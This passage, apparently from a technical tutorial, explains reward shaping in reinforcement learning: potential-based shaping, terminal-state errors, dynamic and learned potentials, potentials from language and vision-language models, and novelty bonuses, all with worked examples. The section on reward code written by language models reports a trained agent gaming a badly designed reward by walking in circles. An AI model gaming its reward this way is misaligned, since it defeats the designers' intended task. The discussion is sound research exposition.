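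The converse still allows other shaping rewards to leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.2 for each move right is not potential-based, but going right is still the best choice in every state. This depends on the task, and with γ = 0.99 the same bonus would be almost ten times too large to preserve the best policy. The abstract of the 1999 paper likewise states that other changes to the reward may give worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task.

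Later research has asked how much a designer must know about the task before other shaping rewards become safe. Jenner and colleagues show that knowing that some transitions are impossible is often not enough. Their converse still holds if, whenever a state has two possible next states, different actions could lead to them. A designer who knows the task fully has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes to the reward that preserve the best policies of a given task.

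### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential for each state is its value under the best policy. In the corridor, S5 gets a potential of 0 because the episode ends there. The table lists the other states' potentials and the total reward for each move, including the task reward.

| State | Potential | Reward for "right" | Reward for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0.6561 | 0 | −0.0656 |
| S1 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.1385 |
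| S2 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.1539 |
| S3 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| S4 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |

Every correct move gives a total reward of 0, including the last, where the task reward of 1 cancels the loss of S4's potential. A step from S1 back to S0 immediately gives 0.9 × 0.6561 − 0.729 = −0.1385, whereas under the task reward alone it would only delay a later reward. The agent no longer needs to look ahead, because the action with the higher immediate reward is always the right one.

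An agent that steps back and forth between S4 and S3 forever loses 0.19 every second step, for a discounted total of −1. Finishing gives 0, so it is better by 1, the same margin as before shaping.

The telescoping sum also holds for the earlier nine-move episode. Its two mistakes, in S2 and S3, now receive rewards of −0.1539 and −0.171, and every other move receives 0. The discounted return from the start is −0.226, which equals the original return of 0.430 minus the potential of S0, 0.656.

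A designer who already knew the best values would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a guess. Ng and colleagues tested this on a square grid where the agent paid 1 per step and had to reach the opposite corner. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, so an agent heading for the goal would make roughly 0.8 units of progress per step. Their estimate of the value was therefore

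Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8

They tried this potential and another half its size. Both sped up learning, although the second was a poor estimate of the values.

In a second task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is the estimated number of steps for the whole task and n is the number of stages completed out of five. After two stages, for example, the potential was −t/2, meaning that an estimated half of the steps remained. The agent's state had to include which flags it had already collected, because a potential can depend only on information in the state.

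Subgoal bonuses can take this form. Suppose a designer wants to give a reward of 0.2 for picking up a key, with γ = 0.99. The designer sets the potential to 0.2 in every state where the agent holds the key and to 0 in all others. The agent then receives 0.198 for the pickup, loses 0.002 for each step it carries the key, and loses 0.2 when it drops the key or the episode ends. Picking up the key repeatedly earns nothing overall, but the agent still gets an immediate signal the first time.

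### What happens when an episode stops

The proof needs the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) to vanish, and this is easy to get wrong in tasks with several possible endings. Suppose an agent can leave a room through exit A, which pays 1, or exit B, which pays 0.5. Both are one step away, the room has a potential of 0 and γ is 0.9. If the designer sets Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1, the shaped returns are

A: 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

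B: 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4

The agent learns to take the worse exit. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) analyses an example of this kind and shows that setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops fixes the problem.

An earlier proposal, to cancel only the shaping reward for the final step, doesn't work. Suppose there is a doorway in front of each exit, and the doorway to B has a potential of 1 while the doorway to A has 0. Entering B's doorway gives a shaping reward of 0.9. Without a shaping reward for the last step, the agent keeps that 0.9 and gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for leaving, a total of 1.35, compared with only 0.9 for exit A. If exit B has a potential of 0 and the final shaping reward is kept, the last step adds a shaping reward of −1, and the total falls to 0.9 + 0.9 × (0.5 − 1) = 0.45, the correct return for B.

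The rule also applies when a time limit ends an episode, so the same state can have its normal potential in one episode and a potential of zero in another that stops there. The rule doesn't apply if the algorithm treats the time limit as an interruption and bootstraps from the value of the last state. A correct estimate of that value under R + F already has Φ subtracted from it, which cancels the leftover term.

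### The same effect from different starting values

Potential-based shaping is closely connected to how the agent initialises its estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents that keep their estimates in a table. The first receives shaping rewards. The second doesn't, but each of its initial estimates Q₂(s, a) is higher than the first agent's Q₁(s, a) by Φ(s).

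Suppose both agents have the same experience. The first agent's TD error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q₁(s′, a′) − Q₁(s, a)

Moving the potentials next to the estimates turns this into

r + γ maxₐ′ [Q₁(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q₁(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The brackets contain the second agent's estimates, so this is also the second agent's TD error. Both agents therefore make the same update, and their estimates still differ by Φ(s). By induction, this holds throughout training.

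The agents also behave the same way if their rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between estimates, because in any given state the second agent's estimates are all higher by the same amount. The most common rules are of this kind, including picking the action with the highest estimate, doing so with occasional random moves, and *softmax*, which gives higher probabilities to actions with higher estimates. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to other TD methods and to eligibility traces.

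A tabular agent therefore gains nothing from potential-based shaping that it could not get from a good initial guess. But a good guess can be worth a great deal. Take the return-to-start corridor with twenty moves, where random play needed about two million steps on average. Suppose the estimates start at the best values and the agent always picks the action with the higher estimate, choosing at random when they are equal. A correct move leaves its estimate unchanged, while a wrong one lowers it, so the agent makes each mistake at most once. A mistake after k correct moves wastes k + 1 steps and happens with probability ½. The average number of steps to the goal is

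20 + ½ × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 125

A bad guess can prevent learning for a long time, even though it doesn't change the best policy. Suppose an agent in the ordinary corridor starts with all its estimates at −1, as if the designer had given every state except S5 a potential of −1. If it first moves left in S0, it stays there, and the target for that move is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. This raises the estimate for moving left above the −1 for moving right, so an agent that always picks the highest estimate will keep moving left forever. If the estimates start at +1 instead, the same move lowers the estimate for moving left below that for moving right, and the agent goes right next.

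Wiewiora, drawing on Koenig and Simmons's work, likewise warns that starting values below the optimal ones can make the search for the goal exponentially long. Grześ mentions a related condition for algorithms that explore by assuming the best about unfamiliar states. These algorithms remain optimistic under shaping if the potential of every state is at least as high as its optimal value.

Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly when the agent uses a table. With a neural network, it is harder to give every state a chosen starting value, so shaping may still be useful. Any function of the state can serve as a potential, whether or not the network could represent it.

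Agents that learn only from complete returns gain less from shaping. It lowers every return from a state by the same amount, whichever action the agent took. This can reduce noise, but it doesn't show which action was better. If two attempts from the same start both fail, their shaped returns are both −Φ(s₀), even if one of them ended right next to the goal. Shaping helps with the unrewarded steps when the agent learns from individual steps or short stretches, as TD methods do.

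The guarantee also assumes that the shaping rewards reach the learning algorithm unaltered. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) examines when it holds under modern training methods such as replay memories, learned critics and reward normalisation, and notes that the classical result covers only potentials that stay fixed during learning. Limiting each reward to the range from −1 to 1 can break the guarantee. For example, consider a four-step loop in which the potential rises by 1 on each of the first three steps and falls by 3 on the last, with γ close to 1. The shaping rewards should add up to roughly zero, but the limit reduces the final loss from about 3 to 1, so the agent gains about 2 each time around the loop.

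### Distance rewards and dead ends

Most shaping rewards used in practice are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Booth, Knox and colleagues note that experts often replace a sparse measure of success with a denser reward designed by trial and error.

A common choice is to reward the agent for ending close to the goal. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studied a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty equal to the remaining distance for stopping anywhere else. Reaching the goal still gives the highest reward, but an agent may have to move away from the goal before it can reach it, for instance to get around a wall. From a dead end close to the goal, every small change in behaviour lowers the reward, so an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps gets stuck.

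In one experiment, an agent trained with PPO, the actor-critic method also used in the RUDDER experiments, had at most 50 steps to find its way through a two-dimensional maze. With the distance reward, it did not reach the goal in any of five runs. It learned to go along a corridor at the top of the maze and stayed there. Hindsight Experience Replay, which needs no distance reward, reached the goal in one of five runs.

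Their remedy, *Sibling Rivalry*, makes two attempts from the same start at the same goal and uses the end of each as a place for the other to avoid. An attempt that misses the goal g and ends in state s, while its sibling ends in ḡ, receives

min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)]

where d is distance. Suppose both attempts end in the same dead end, 3 units from the goal. Each receives −3. If one of them instead ends 4 units from the goal but 3 units from its sibling, it receives −4 + 3 = −1, so moving away from the dead end now pays. The closer attempt would receive 0, but the algorithm normally ignores it unless it reached the goal or the two attempts ended near each other. Otherwise the agent would keep learning to return to the dead end.

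With this change, PPO found the goal in all five runs, in this maze and in a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot. The method needs two attempts with the same goal, usually from the same start. This is easy to arrange in a simulator but may not be elsewhere.

Turning the distance into a potential might not have solved the maze either. It would preserve the best policy, as the original distance reward already did, but it would also give all failed attempts the same total reward. The theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, so the agent may still fail to find it.

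### Reward code written by language models

Designers now also ask language models to write shaping rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine grid tasks and four simulated robot tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 read a description of each task and wrote a Python function that calculated the reward. An agent then trained on that reward with PPO, for 3,000 episodes in the grid tasks. Most results are averages over ten runs.

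In one condition, the model wrote the function once. In another, it could revise the function up to three times after trial runs of 500 episodes. An automatic check reported signs of problems to the model, such as a high shaped reward with few successes. The table shows the agent's success rate on five of the grid tasks at the end of training.

| Task | No shaping | Written once | Revised | Written by people |
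|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 (key, door, goal) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Shaping helped most where the task had clear subgoals, such as fetching a key. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agents did best with no shaping. On the hardest tasks, no version of the reward helped much.

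The DoorKey runs averaged 58.3% but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47 points. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. They attributed 96% of the variation in success to the choice of reward function, although the uncertainty interval extends down to 66%.

One of the bad functions repeated the bicycle failure. It gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, completing the task only about 5% of the time. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, an endless series of these rewards can have a discounted total of up to 0.02/0.01 = 2, whereas finishing a task in this set gives at most 1. Other functions failed because the model used the programming interface incorrectly, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

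The gains from revision are harder to interpret than they appear in the table, because the revising model also received a list of common mistakes to avoid. When it received only the numerical results of the trial runs, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. With the list but no diagnosis of the particular function, success was 87.6% and 70.7%. Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the same complete instructions and compared writing the function once with being able to revise it. None of the six differences across the two tasks was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With their first functions, Claude Opus 5 reached 91.1% on DoorKey and DeepSeek V4 Pro 99.5%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving a capable model a list of known failures before it starts.

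The automatic check could also do harm. The robot running and hopping tasks had no yes-or-no measure of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero. The check reported reward hacking after every trial, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

None of these functions had to be potential-based, so even the successful ones aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that a one-time bonus for a subgoal prevents the agent from accumulating reward endlessly but can still change which behaviour is best. For example, if a task has a quick route to the goal and a slower one past a key the agent doesn't need, a large enough bonus for the key makes the slower route better.

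## Using the agent's own value estimates as a shaping reward

The ideal potential for each state is its value under the best policy, which a designer rarely knows. But most agents already estimate values as they learn, and those estimates could serve as a potential that improves during training. With Φ(s) = V(s), the shaped reward for a step is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the TD error. In the corridor, if the values are correct for an agent that moves at random, the TD error is positive for every move right and negative for every move left, so an agent that looked only at its next reward would choose correctly in every state.

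### Do the estimates add anything new?

The agent calculates these shaping rewards from estimates it already has, so it's unclear whether it can learn anything from them. They don't help it find the environment's first reward. If all estimates start at zero, the shaping reward is zero at every step until the agent succeeds.

After that, the effect depends on how the agent learns. Suppose it uses TD(0) with the potential ηV(s), where η sets the strength of the shaping. The update is

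V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

which is the same as

V(s) ← V(s) + α(1 + η) [r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is ordinary TD learning with a larger step size and a smaller reward. In the corridor with α = 0.1 and η = 1, the estimate for S0 gets halfway to its final value after 24 successful episodes instead of 47. But an unshaped learner with α = 0.2 would be just as fast, so the objection is correct for TD(0).

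Q-learning changes a little more. The best action's value converges to 1/(1 + η) of its usual size, while the other actions' values stay as far below it as before. With η = 1, the values of going right and left in S0 become 0.328 and 0.262 instead of 0.656 and 0.590. The gap is still 0.066, but it is now 20% of the best value instead of 10%, which might make it easier for a neural network to learn.

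If an agent trains its policy on complete returns, its shaped return is the observed return minus the value estimate. Subtracting the estimate reduces noise, but the shaped return is still available only at the end of the episode. With generalised advantage estimation, the value estimates let the agent look less far ahead, because later TD errors get less weight and a move's credit depends mostly on the next few steps.

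### Changing potentials and old experience

The proof that shaping preserves the best policy relies on each state's potential cancelling, which may not happen if the potential changes during training. Suppose S4's potential rises from 0.5 when the agent enters to 0.8 when it leaves. If the agent gains 0.9 × 0.5 on entering but loses 0.8 on leaving, the two do not cancel.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee still holds if each state keeps the potential it had when the agent arrived there:

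F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Here Φₖ is the potential function when the agent arrives in s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the potential function when it arrives in s′. In the example, the agent loses 0.5 on leaving S4, even if the potential of S4 has changed by then. All later potentials cancel, so shaping lowers each episode's return by only Φ₀(s₀).

Devlin and Kudenko showed that an agent can settle on a policy even if its rewards never settle, which some researchers had argued was impossible. They demonstrated this with random potentials that never stopped changing. They also proved that no choice of starting estimates reproduces the effect of a changing potential, because starting estimates can't reflect later changes. Wiewiora's equivalence therefore applies only to fixed potentials.

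The rule makes the rewards cancel along an episode as the agent lives through it. An agent with a replay memory learns from single transitions collected at different times, and there the rule isn't enough. Return to the room where exit A pays 1 and exit B pays 0.5, with a potential of zero outside. Suppose the agent stored its moves through A when the room's potential was 0.8, and its moves through B after the potential had fallen to 0. The stored rewards are

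A: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

B: 0.5 − 0 = 0.5

An agent that replays these transitions learns to take the worse exit. To prevent this, the agent can store only the task reward and recalculate the shaping reward from the current potential. A potential of 0.8 then gives 0.2 for A and −0.3 for the other exit, and a potential of 0 gives 1 and 0.5, so A is better in both cases. However, every change in the potential also changes the correct shaped values, which the agent then has to relearn. A potential that changes quickly can therefore slow learning even if every reward is up to date.

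### Potentials learned alongside the values

Adamczyk and colleagues added their method to DQN and trained it on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps each, with five runs per setting. They tried six values of η from 0.5 to 10 and reported the best one for each game. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and by more than 100% in five, but fell in six. The median score over all games rose from 45% to 60% of human level.

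Choosing the best of six settings for each game favours the shaped version, since plain DQN had only one. The TD(0) result is also a reason to compare the shaped version with a DQN whose step size and reward scale had been tuned. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from shaping. Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence only for η below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 for the discount factor of 0.99 they used. Yet η ≈ 2 worked best overall. Their proof assumes that each update replaces the whole estimate. DQN moves its estimates by small steps, which may be why it tolerates a much larger η.

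A learned potential is more useful if the agent can learn it faster than its detailed value estimates. In *Learning Potential for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning with Tile Coding*, Grześ and Kudenko have the agent learn two sets of values at once. The detailed set guides its actions, while a coarser set, in which many states share one value, serves as the potential. *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2010) develops the idea of learning the potential in parallel with the task.

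In a corridor of 20 states, for example, the coarse set might be four blocks of five states. With a step size of 1, value takes 20 successful episodes to reach the first state but only four to reach the first block. From then on, the agent gets a positive reward whenever it crosses into the next block, long before its detailed estimates there have changed. However, the blocks must suit the task. If a wall runs through a block, the states on both sides get the same potential, even though one side may be much further from the goal.

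The potential can also come from earlier tasks. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) train an agent on a series of related problems, from which it learns to predict the value of states it hasn't visited. In a new problem, these predictions give the agent information that its own value estimates don't yet contain.

### Paying for a value guess while shortening the horizon

Shaping doesn't by itself make an agent look less far ahead. Even with a perfect potential, an algorithm with a discount factor of 0.99 still tries to estimate the effects of each action over about 100 steps. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lower the discount factor at the same time. Given a guess h(s) of each state's best value, their method, HuRL, trains the agent with

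r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and γ̃ = λγ

where λ is between 0 and 1. The agent's target for an action becomes

r + γ[(1 − λ)h(s′) + λV(s′)]

so the value of the next state is a weighted average of the guess and the agent's own estimate. With λ = 1, this is the original problem. With λ = 0, the agent simply picks the action with the highest r + γh(s′). For γ = 0.99, setting λ to 0.95 shortens the horizon from 100 steps to about 17.

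The guess can be far from the true values and still be useful. In the corridor, the values for random moves are all too low, but they rise towards the goal, so even with λ = 0 the agent always moves right.

But a guess that ranks states wrongly can change the best policy. Suppose h is 0.5 for S1 and 0 everywhere else. The agent then receives a reward of 0.45(1 − λ) each time it arrives in S1, which it can do every second step by moving back and forth. If λ is below about 0.57, this is worth more than going to S5. HuRL therefore raises λ towards 1 during training, so the guess has less influence as the agent gains experience.

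Cheng and colleagues prove that the shortfall of any policy is the sum of two terms. One is the *regret*, which measures how far the agent is from the best policy for the shortened problem. The other is the *bias* from solving the shortened problem instead of the original. If the guess is within ε of the best value in every state, the bias is at most

ε(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that is about 35ε. This is a worst case. Adding the same constant to every guess makes no difference. Guesses that are too low tend to do less harm than guesses that are too high. If every state has a step that leads to a result at least as good as the guess for that state, only errors along the best path contribute to the bias. The value of any actual policy meets this condition. The guess of 0.5 for S1 does not, because every step from S1 leads to a state with a guess of 0.

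The experiments ran each method 30 times on simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target and received a reward of −1 at every step until it got there. The guess was based on the remaining distance. SAC, a standard algorithm for robot control, struggled both on its own and with potential-based shaping, while HuRL converged much faster. In four other tasks, a network learned the guess from the returns of earlier policies. HuRL was faster again, although the gain was small for the running robot HalfCheetah, and it may have settled on a worse policy for the swimming robot.

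Potential-based shaping with the same guesses did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues suggest this was because the shaping changed the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive, and did nothing to shorten the algorithm's horizon. Lowering the discount factor with a guess of zero didn't help either, so the improvement depended on combining a shorter horizon with an informative guess.

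### How shaping can speed up learning

One way to describe this benefit is Laud and DeJong's *reward horizon* (2003), which is roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead to tell from the rewards alone which action is better. From S0 of the corridor, the horizon is five steps with the task reward and one step with a perfect potential.

A good guess can also reduce how much the agent has to explore. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022), Gupta, Zhai and colleagues analyse an algorithm called UCBVI, which gives itself a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. Their version also receives a guess Ṽ(s) of each state's best value and a factor β, such that the true value is never more than βṼ(s). It uses them in two ways:

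- It makes the exploration bonus smaller where the guess is low.
- It reduces any value estimate above βṼ(s) to that limit.

Suppose the best action in some state is worth 0.8. Moving left earns no immediate reward and leads to a state whose value is guessed to be 0.4. If β = 1.5, that state can be worth at most 0.6. After enough visits to learn where the move leads, the agent stops going left and never has to explore the states that lie only in that direction.

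This lowers the upper bound on how much reward the agent forgoes while learning. The main term depends on the square root of the number of states that the guess can't rule out, instead of the total number of states. A factor of H², where H is the episode length, also becomes Hβ times the largest guess. For 100-step episodes with a single reward of 1 and β = 1.5, this factor falls from 10,000 to at most 150. Because this compares upper bounds, actual learning may not speed up by that much.

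Simulations in three mazes supported the analysis. The guess helped most when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal on one side, because the agent could ignore the other half. It helped less in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. However, Gupta and colleagues made their guesses by distorting the true optimal values, which a designer wouldn't have. They also used the guesses to limit bonuses and estimates instead of adding them to the reward as a potential-based term, so the theorem doesn't directly cover ordinary shaping.

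The condition on β also explains why an agent's own early estimates can't provide this benefit. If the estimates are all zero, no multiple of them is as large as a positive true value.

### Potential-based rewards in a running robot

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared potential-based and direct shaping on a task with a much larger state space. A simulated humanoid had to run at a commanded speed. Three extra rewards encouraged it to stay upright, keep its body at a height of 0.60 metres and move its legs symmetrically. The researchers either gave the agent these rewards at every step or used them as potentials and gave it only the change from one step to the next.

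Potential-based shaping learned only slightly faster over ten runs. Its main advantage was consistency, with a variance in final return between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 without shaping. It was also far less sensitive to the weight of each extra reward, which the researchers varied from a tenth to ten times its normal value. With large weights, the directly rewarded robots concentrated on the extra rewards and got worse at the task. Even with normal weights, direct shaping kept the body at 0.596 metres, close to the suggested height, while the potential-based version settled at 0.639 metres and earned slightly more task reward.

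These rewards were not strictly potential-based. Training was unstable with the discounted form, so Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping reward and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Their discount factor for learning was 0.99, so omitting γ added a direct reward of only 1% of the potential, which may have been too little to affect the outcome much.

### Why a constant can matter

Adding a constant to a potential does not change which policy is best. But in 2025 Müller and Kudenko found that it matters when the agent uses a neural network. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, γ = 0.99, and the agent is 200 steps away. The shaping rewards are

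One step closer: 0.99 × (−199) + 200 = 2.99

One step further away: 0.99 × (−201) + 200 = 1.01

Both moves earn a positive reward, but the better move earns more. A network's estimates usually start near zero, so an agent that tries the wrong move first may keep repeating it, as the corridor agent did earlier when its estimates started too low. Adding 200 to the potential changes the rewards to 0.99 for the better move and −0.99 for the wrong one.

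The constant must not be too large either. If the last state before the goal has a potential of 2 and the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the shaped reward for reaching it is 1 − 2 = −1. Müller and Kudenko (2026) avoid this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* by keeping every potential between 0 and 0.9 when the goal reward is 1.

### Potentials from vision-language and language models

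Their 2026 method gets its potential from a *vision-language model*, a model that takes both images and text as input. It works as follows:

1. The robot acts in its environment, and the program stores images of what happens.
2. The vision-language model receives two of the images and a description of the goal, and picks the image that shows more progress.
3. A smaller network learns from many such choices to give each image a score, which becomes its potential.
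4. The program recalculates the shaping rewards in the replay memory whenever the potential changes.

They tested it on seven simulated tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a microwave, with five runs each. The method improved on the sparse reward in all seven, although only slightly in two. In the button task, it also did better than a reward designed by people.

The model's choices were often wrong. For the four tabletop tasks, a model with 16 billion parameters was right between 48% and 59% of the time, while always picking the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time. It chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons. For the three kitchen tasks, another model was right between 60% and 75% of the time. When the researchers added similar scores directly to the task reward, the agent learned poorly in the button task and two of the kitchen tasks. When the scores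 were used as a potential instead, their inaccuracy affected only the speed of learning.

In a further test on one task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave the right answer a chosen fraction of the time. Learning was clearly faster when at least 60% of the answers were right. Agents given mostly wrong answers did worse at first than agents without shaping but eventually overtook them, even when every answer was wrong. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping may have caused more exploration. If so, some of the benefit with real models may also come from exploration rather than from correct answers.

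Language models can provide potentials too. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a model divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress towards the current one. They argue that these scores can't change the best policy, however wrong the scores are, and confirm this for four potentials in a three-state problem. They don't claim the method speeds up learning.

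The argument does not cover changes of subgoal. The shaping reward uses the old subgoal for both states in a step, and the next step starts with the new one. Suppose the agent picks up a key, giving the finished subgoal a score of 1, and the next subgoal, opening a door, starts at 0.2. The agent gains 0.99 × 1 for reaching the state but loses only 0.2 on leaving it. After discounting, about 0.79 remains as a bonus for finishing the subgoal, which can make an unnecessary detour worthwhile. The three-state test used one fixed potential at a time, so it could not reveal this problem. Devlin and Kudenko's rule would fix the problem, because the step that completes a subgoal would then add γ times the new subgoal's score.

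Unnecessary subgoals are a realistic concern. Hounwanou and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter model to plan 20 grid tasks. On average, its plans contained 54.8% of the subgoals in reference plans written by people, plus 5.3 subgoals that matched none of those in the reference plans.

### Learning progress from successful robot attempts

An agent that sometimes succeeds can learn what progress looks like by comparing its successes with its failures. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, turn this comparison into a reward:

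r′ = r + c × log(p⁺/p⁻)

Here p⁺ is the proportion of successful episodes that contain a particular state and action at a given step, and p⁻ is the same proportion for failures. The weight c scales the extra reward. If a robot grips a handle at step 20 in 40% of its successes but only 10% of its failures, the extra reward is c × log 4, or about 1.39c. The logarithm is limited to a fixed range because either proportion can be zero. Real robots rarely repeat a state exactly, so a network trained to distinguish successes from failures estimates the ratio.

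This reward is not potential-based, but Tsao and colleagues prove that it preserves the best policy if every action has a fixed result. An agent that repeats a step from a successful episode can then always finish the episode the same way, so following the extra reward never leads it into a dead end.

This guarantee can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose route A succeeds 60% of the time, and the agent can tell after the first step whether it will succeed. Route B succeeds 70% of the time, but the agent can't tell until the end. If the agent has tried both equally often and the logarithm is limited to the range from −5 to 5, each later step on A gives 5c in a successful episode and −5c in a failed one, an average of c. Each step on B gives only 0.23c. Over ten steps, even c = 0.05 is enough to make the worse route look better.

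The method nevertheless worked well on robots, where results are not perfectly predictable. The researchers used reinforcement learning to improve policies that had already learned from human demonstrations. On four simulated tasks, they trained π₀, a 3.3-billion-parameter model that controls robots from images and instructions. With the shaping reward, it reached 90% success in about half as many steps as with the task reward alone. On a real robot arm, the method reached more than 80% success at picking up an object, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With only the task reward, the arm failed to improve on the first two of these tasks.

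Both successes and failures contributed to learning. Mixing successful episodes into the set of failures slowed learning. In the simulated tasks, adding new successes during training worked better than keeping only the initial ones. But when training began with 200 successful demonstrations instead of a trained policy, the method did no better than GAIL, an older method that rewards a robot for behaving like its demonstrations. The agent always had examples of success before training began, so these experiments don't show how it could find a first success on its own.

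## Rewards for novelty and surprise

An agent that has never earned a reward has no value to carry back to earlier states and no successes to compare with its failures. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla note in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* that several methods that learn a shaping reward also can't start until the agent has earned a reward.

But even a failed attempt shows the agent where it has been and what its actions did. An intrinsic reward for novelty uses this information to pay the agent for reaching states that it has rarely seen or can't yet predict. The agent then learns from a weighted sum:

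r = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much task reward the agent will give up for novelty. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) varied β in a task where a car must escape from a valley. A wide range of values worked well, but above that range the agent put exploring ahead of collecting the reward, and below it the agent behaved as if there were no bonus.

Novelty bonuses are usually not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that two recent bonuses are not potential-based. Most novelty bonuses shrink as the agent gains experience, which limits their effect on the final policy. A designer can also lower β during training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias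 the final policy.

### Counting visits

If the agent can keep a table of states, it can count its visits N to each one and add a bonus of β/√N to its reward. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average over N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A bonus of β/N would fall faster, to 0.01 by the hundredth visit. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a proof that no bonus this small can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent stops exploring too soon.

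They also describe an earlier algorithm that puts the bonus inside the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′) + β/√N(s, a)]

Here the agent estimates R and the average from experience. The bonus works like any other reward in the equation, so it also raises the values of the states that lead to it. An agent can therefore head for an unfamiliar place many steps away.

In the return-to-start corridor with twenty moves, random play needs about two million steps to reach the goal. Suppose the agent has moved at random for 1,024 steps and has never gone past S9. On average, half of those steps end in S0, a quarter in S1, an eighth in S2, and so on, so it has reached S9 about once. The agent gets a bonus for arriving in each state, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The last two columns of the table show how much better "right" is than "left". The first of them counts only the next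 bonus, and the second shows the difference after Q-learning has carried all the bonuses back, with the counts held fixed.

| State | Visits | Bonus for arriving | Lead of "right", next bonus only | Lead of "right", bonuses carried back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 512 | 0.044 | 0.018 | 0.232 |
| S2 | 128 | 0.088 | 0.081 | 0.703 |
| S4 | 32 | 0.177 | 0.206 | 1.110 |
| S6 | 8 | 0.354 | 0.456 | 1.262 |

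In S0, the next bonus alone gives going right only a slight advantage, which disappears once the agent has visited S1 as often as S0. Carrying later bonuses back to S0 makes the advantage more than twelve times larger.

An agent that follows these values walks straight to S9, which happens in only one of 512 attempts under random play. In S9 it has tried only "left". If it also counts actions, the untried move, "right", has the largest bonus and takes it to S10. If its estimates kept up with every new count and it always headed for the outermost untried move, it would need 97.5 more steps on average to reach the goal. Twenty of these are the moves to the right, and the other 77.5 come from trying "left" first in about half of the ten new states. A real agent takes longer, because its estimates lag behind the counts and it returns to other states it has seldom visited.

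The bonuses can still outweigh the task reward after the agent has found it. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, γ is 0.99, and the bonus is β/√N with β = 0.05. The discounted bonuses from wandering forever among states with N visits each add up to about 0.05/√N × 1/(1 − γ) = 5/√N. This is more than the reward for reaching the goal until every state has had 25 visits.

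### Pseudo-counts for large state spaces

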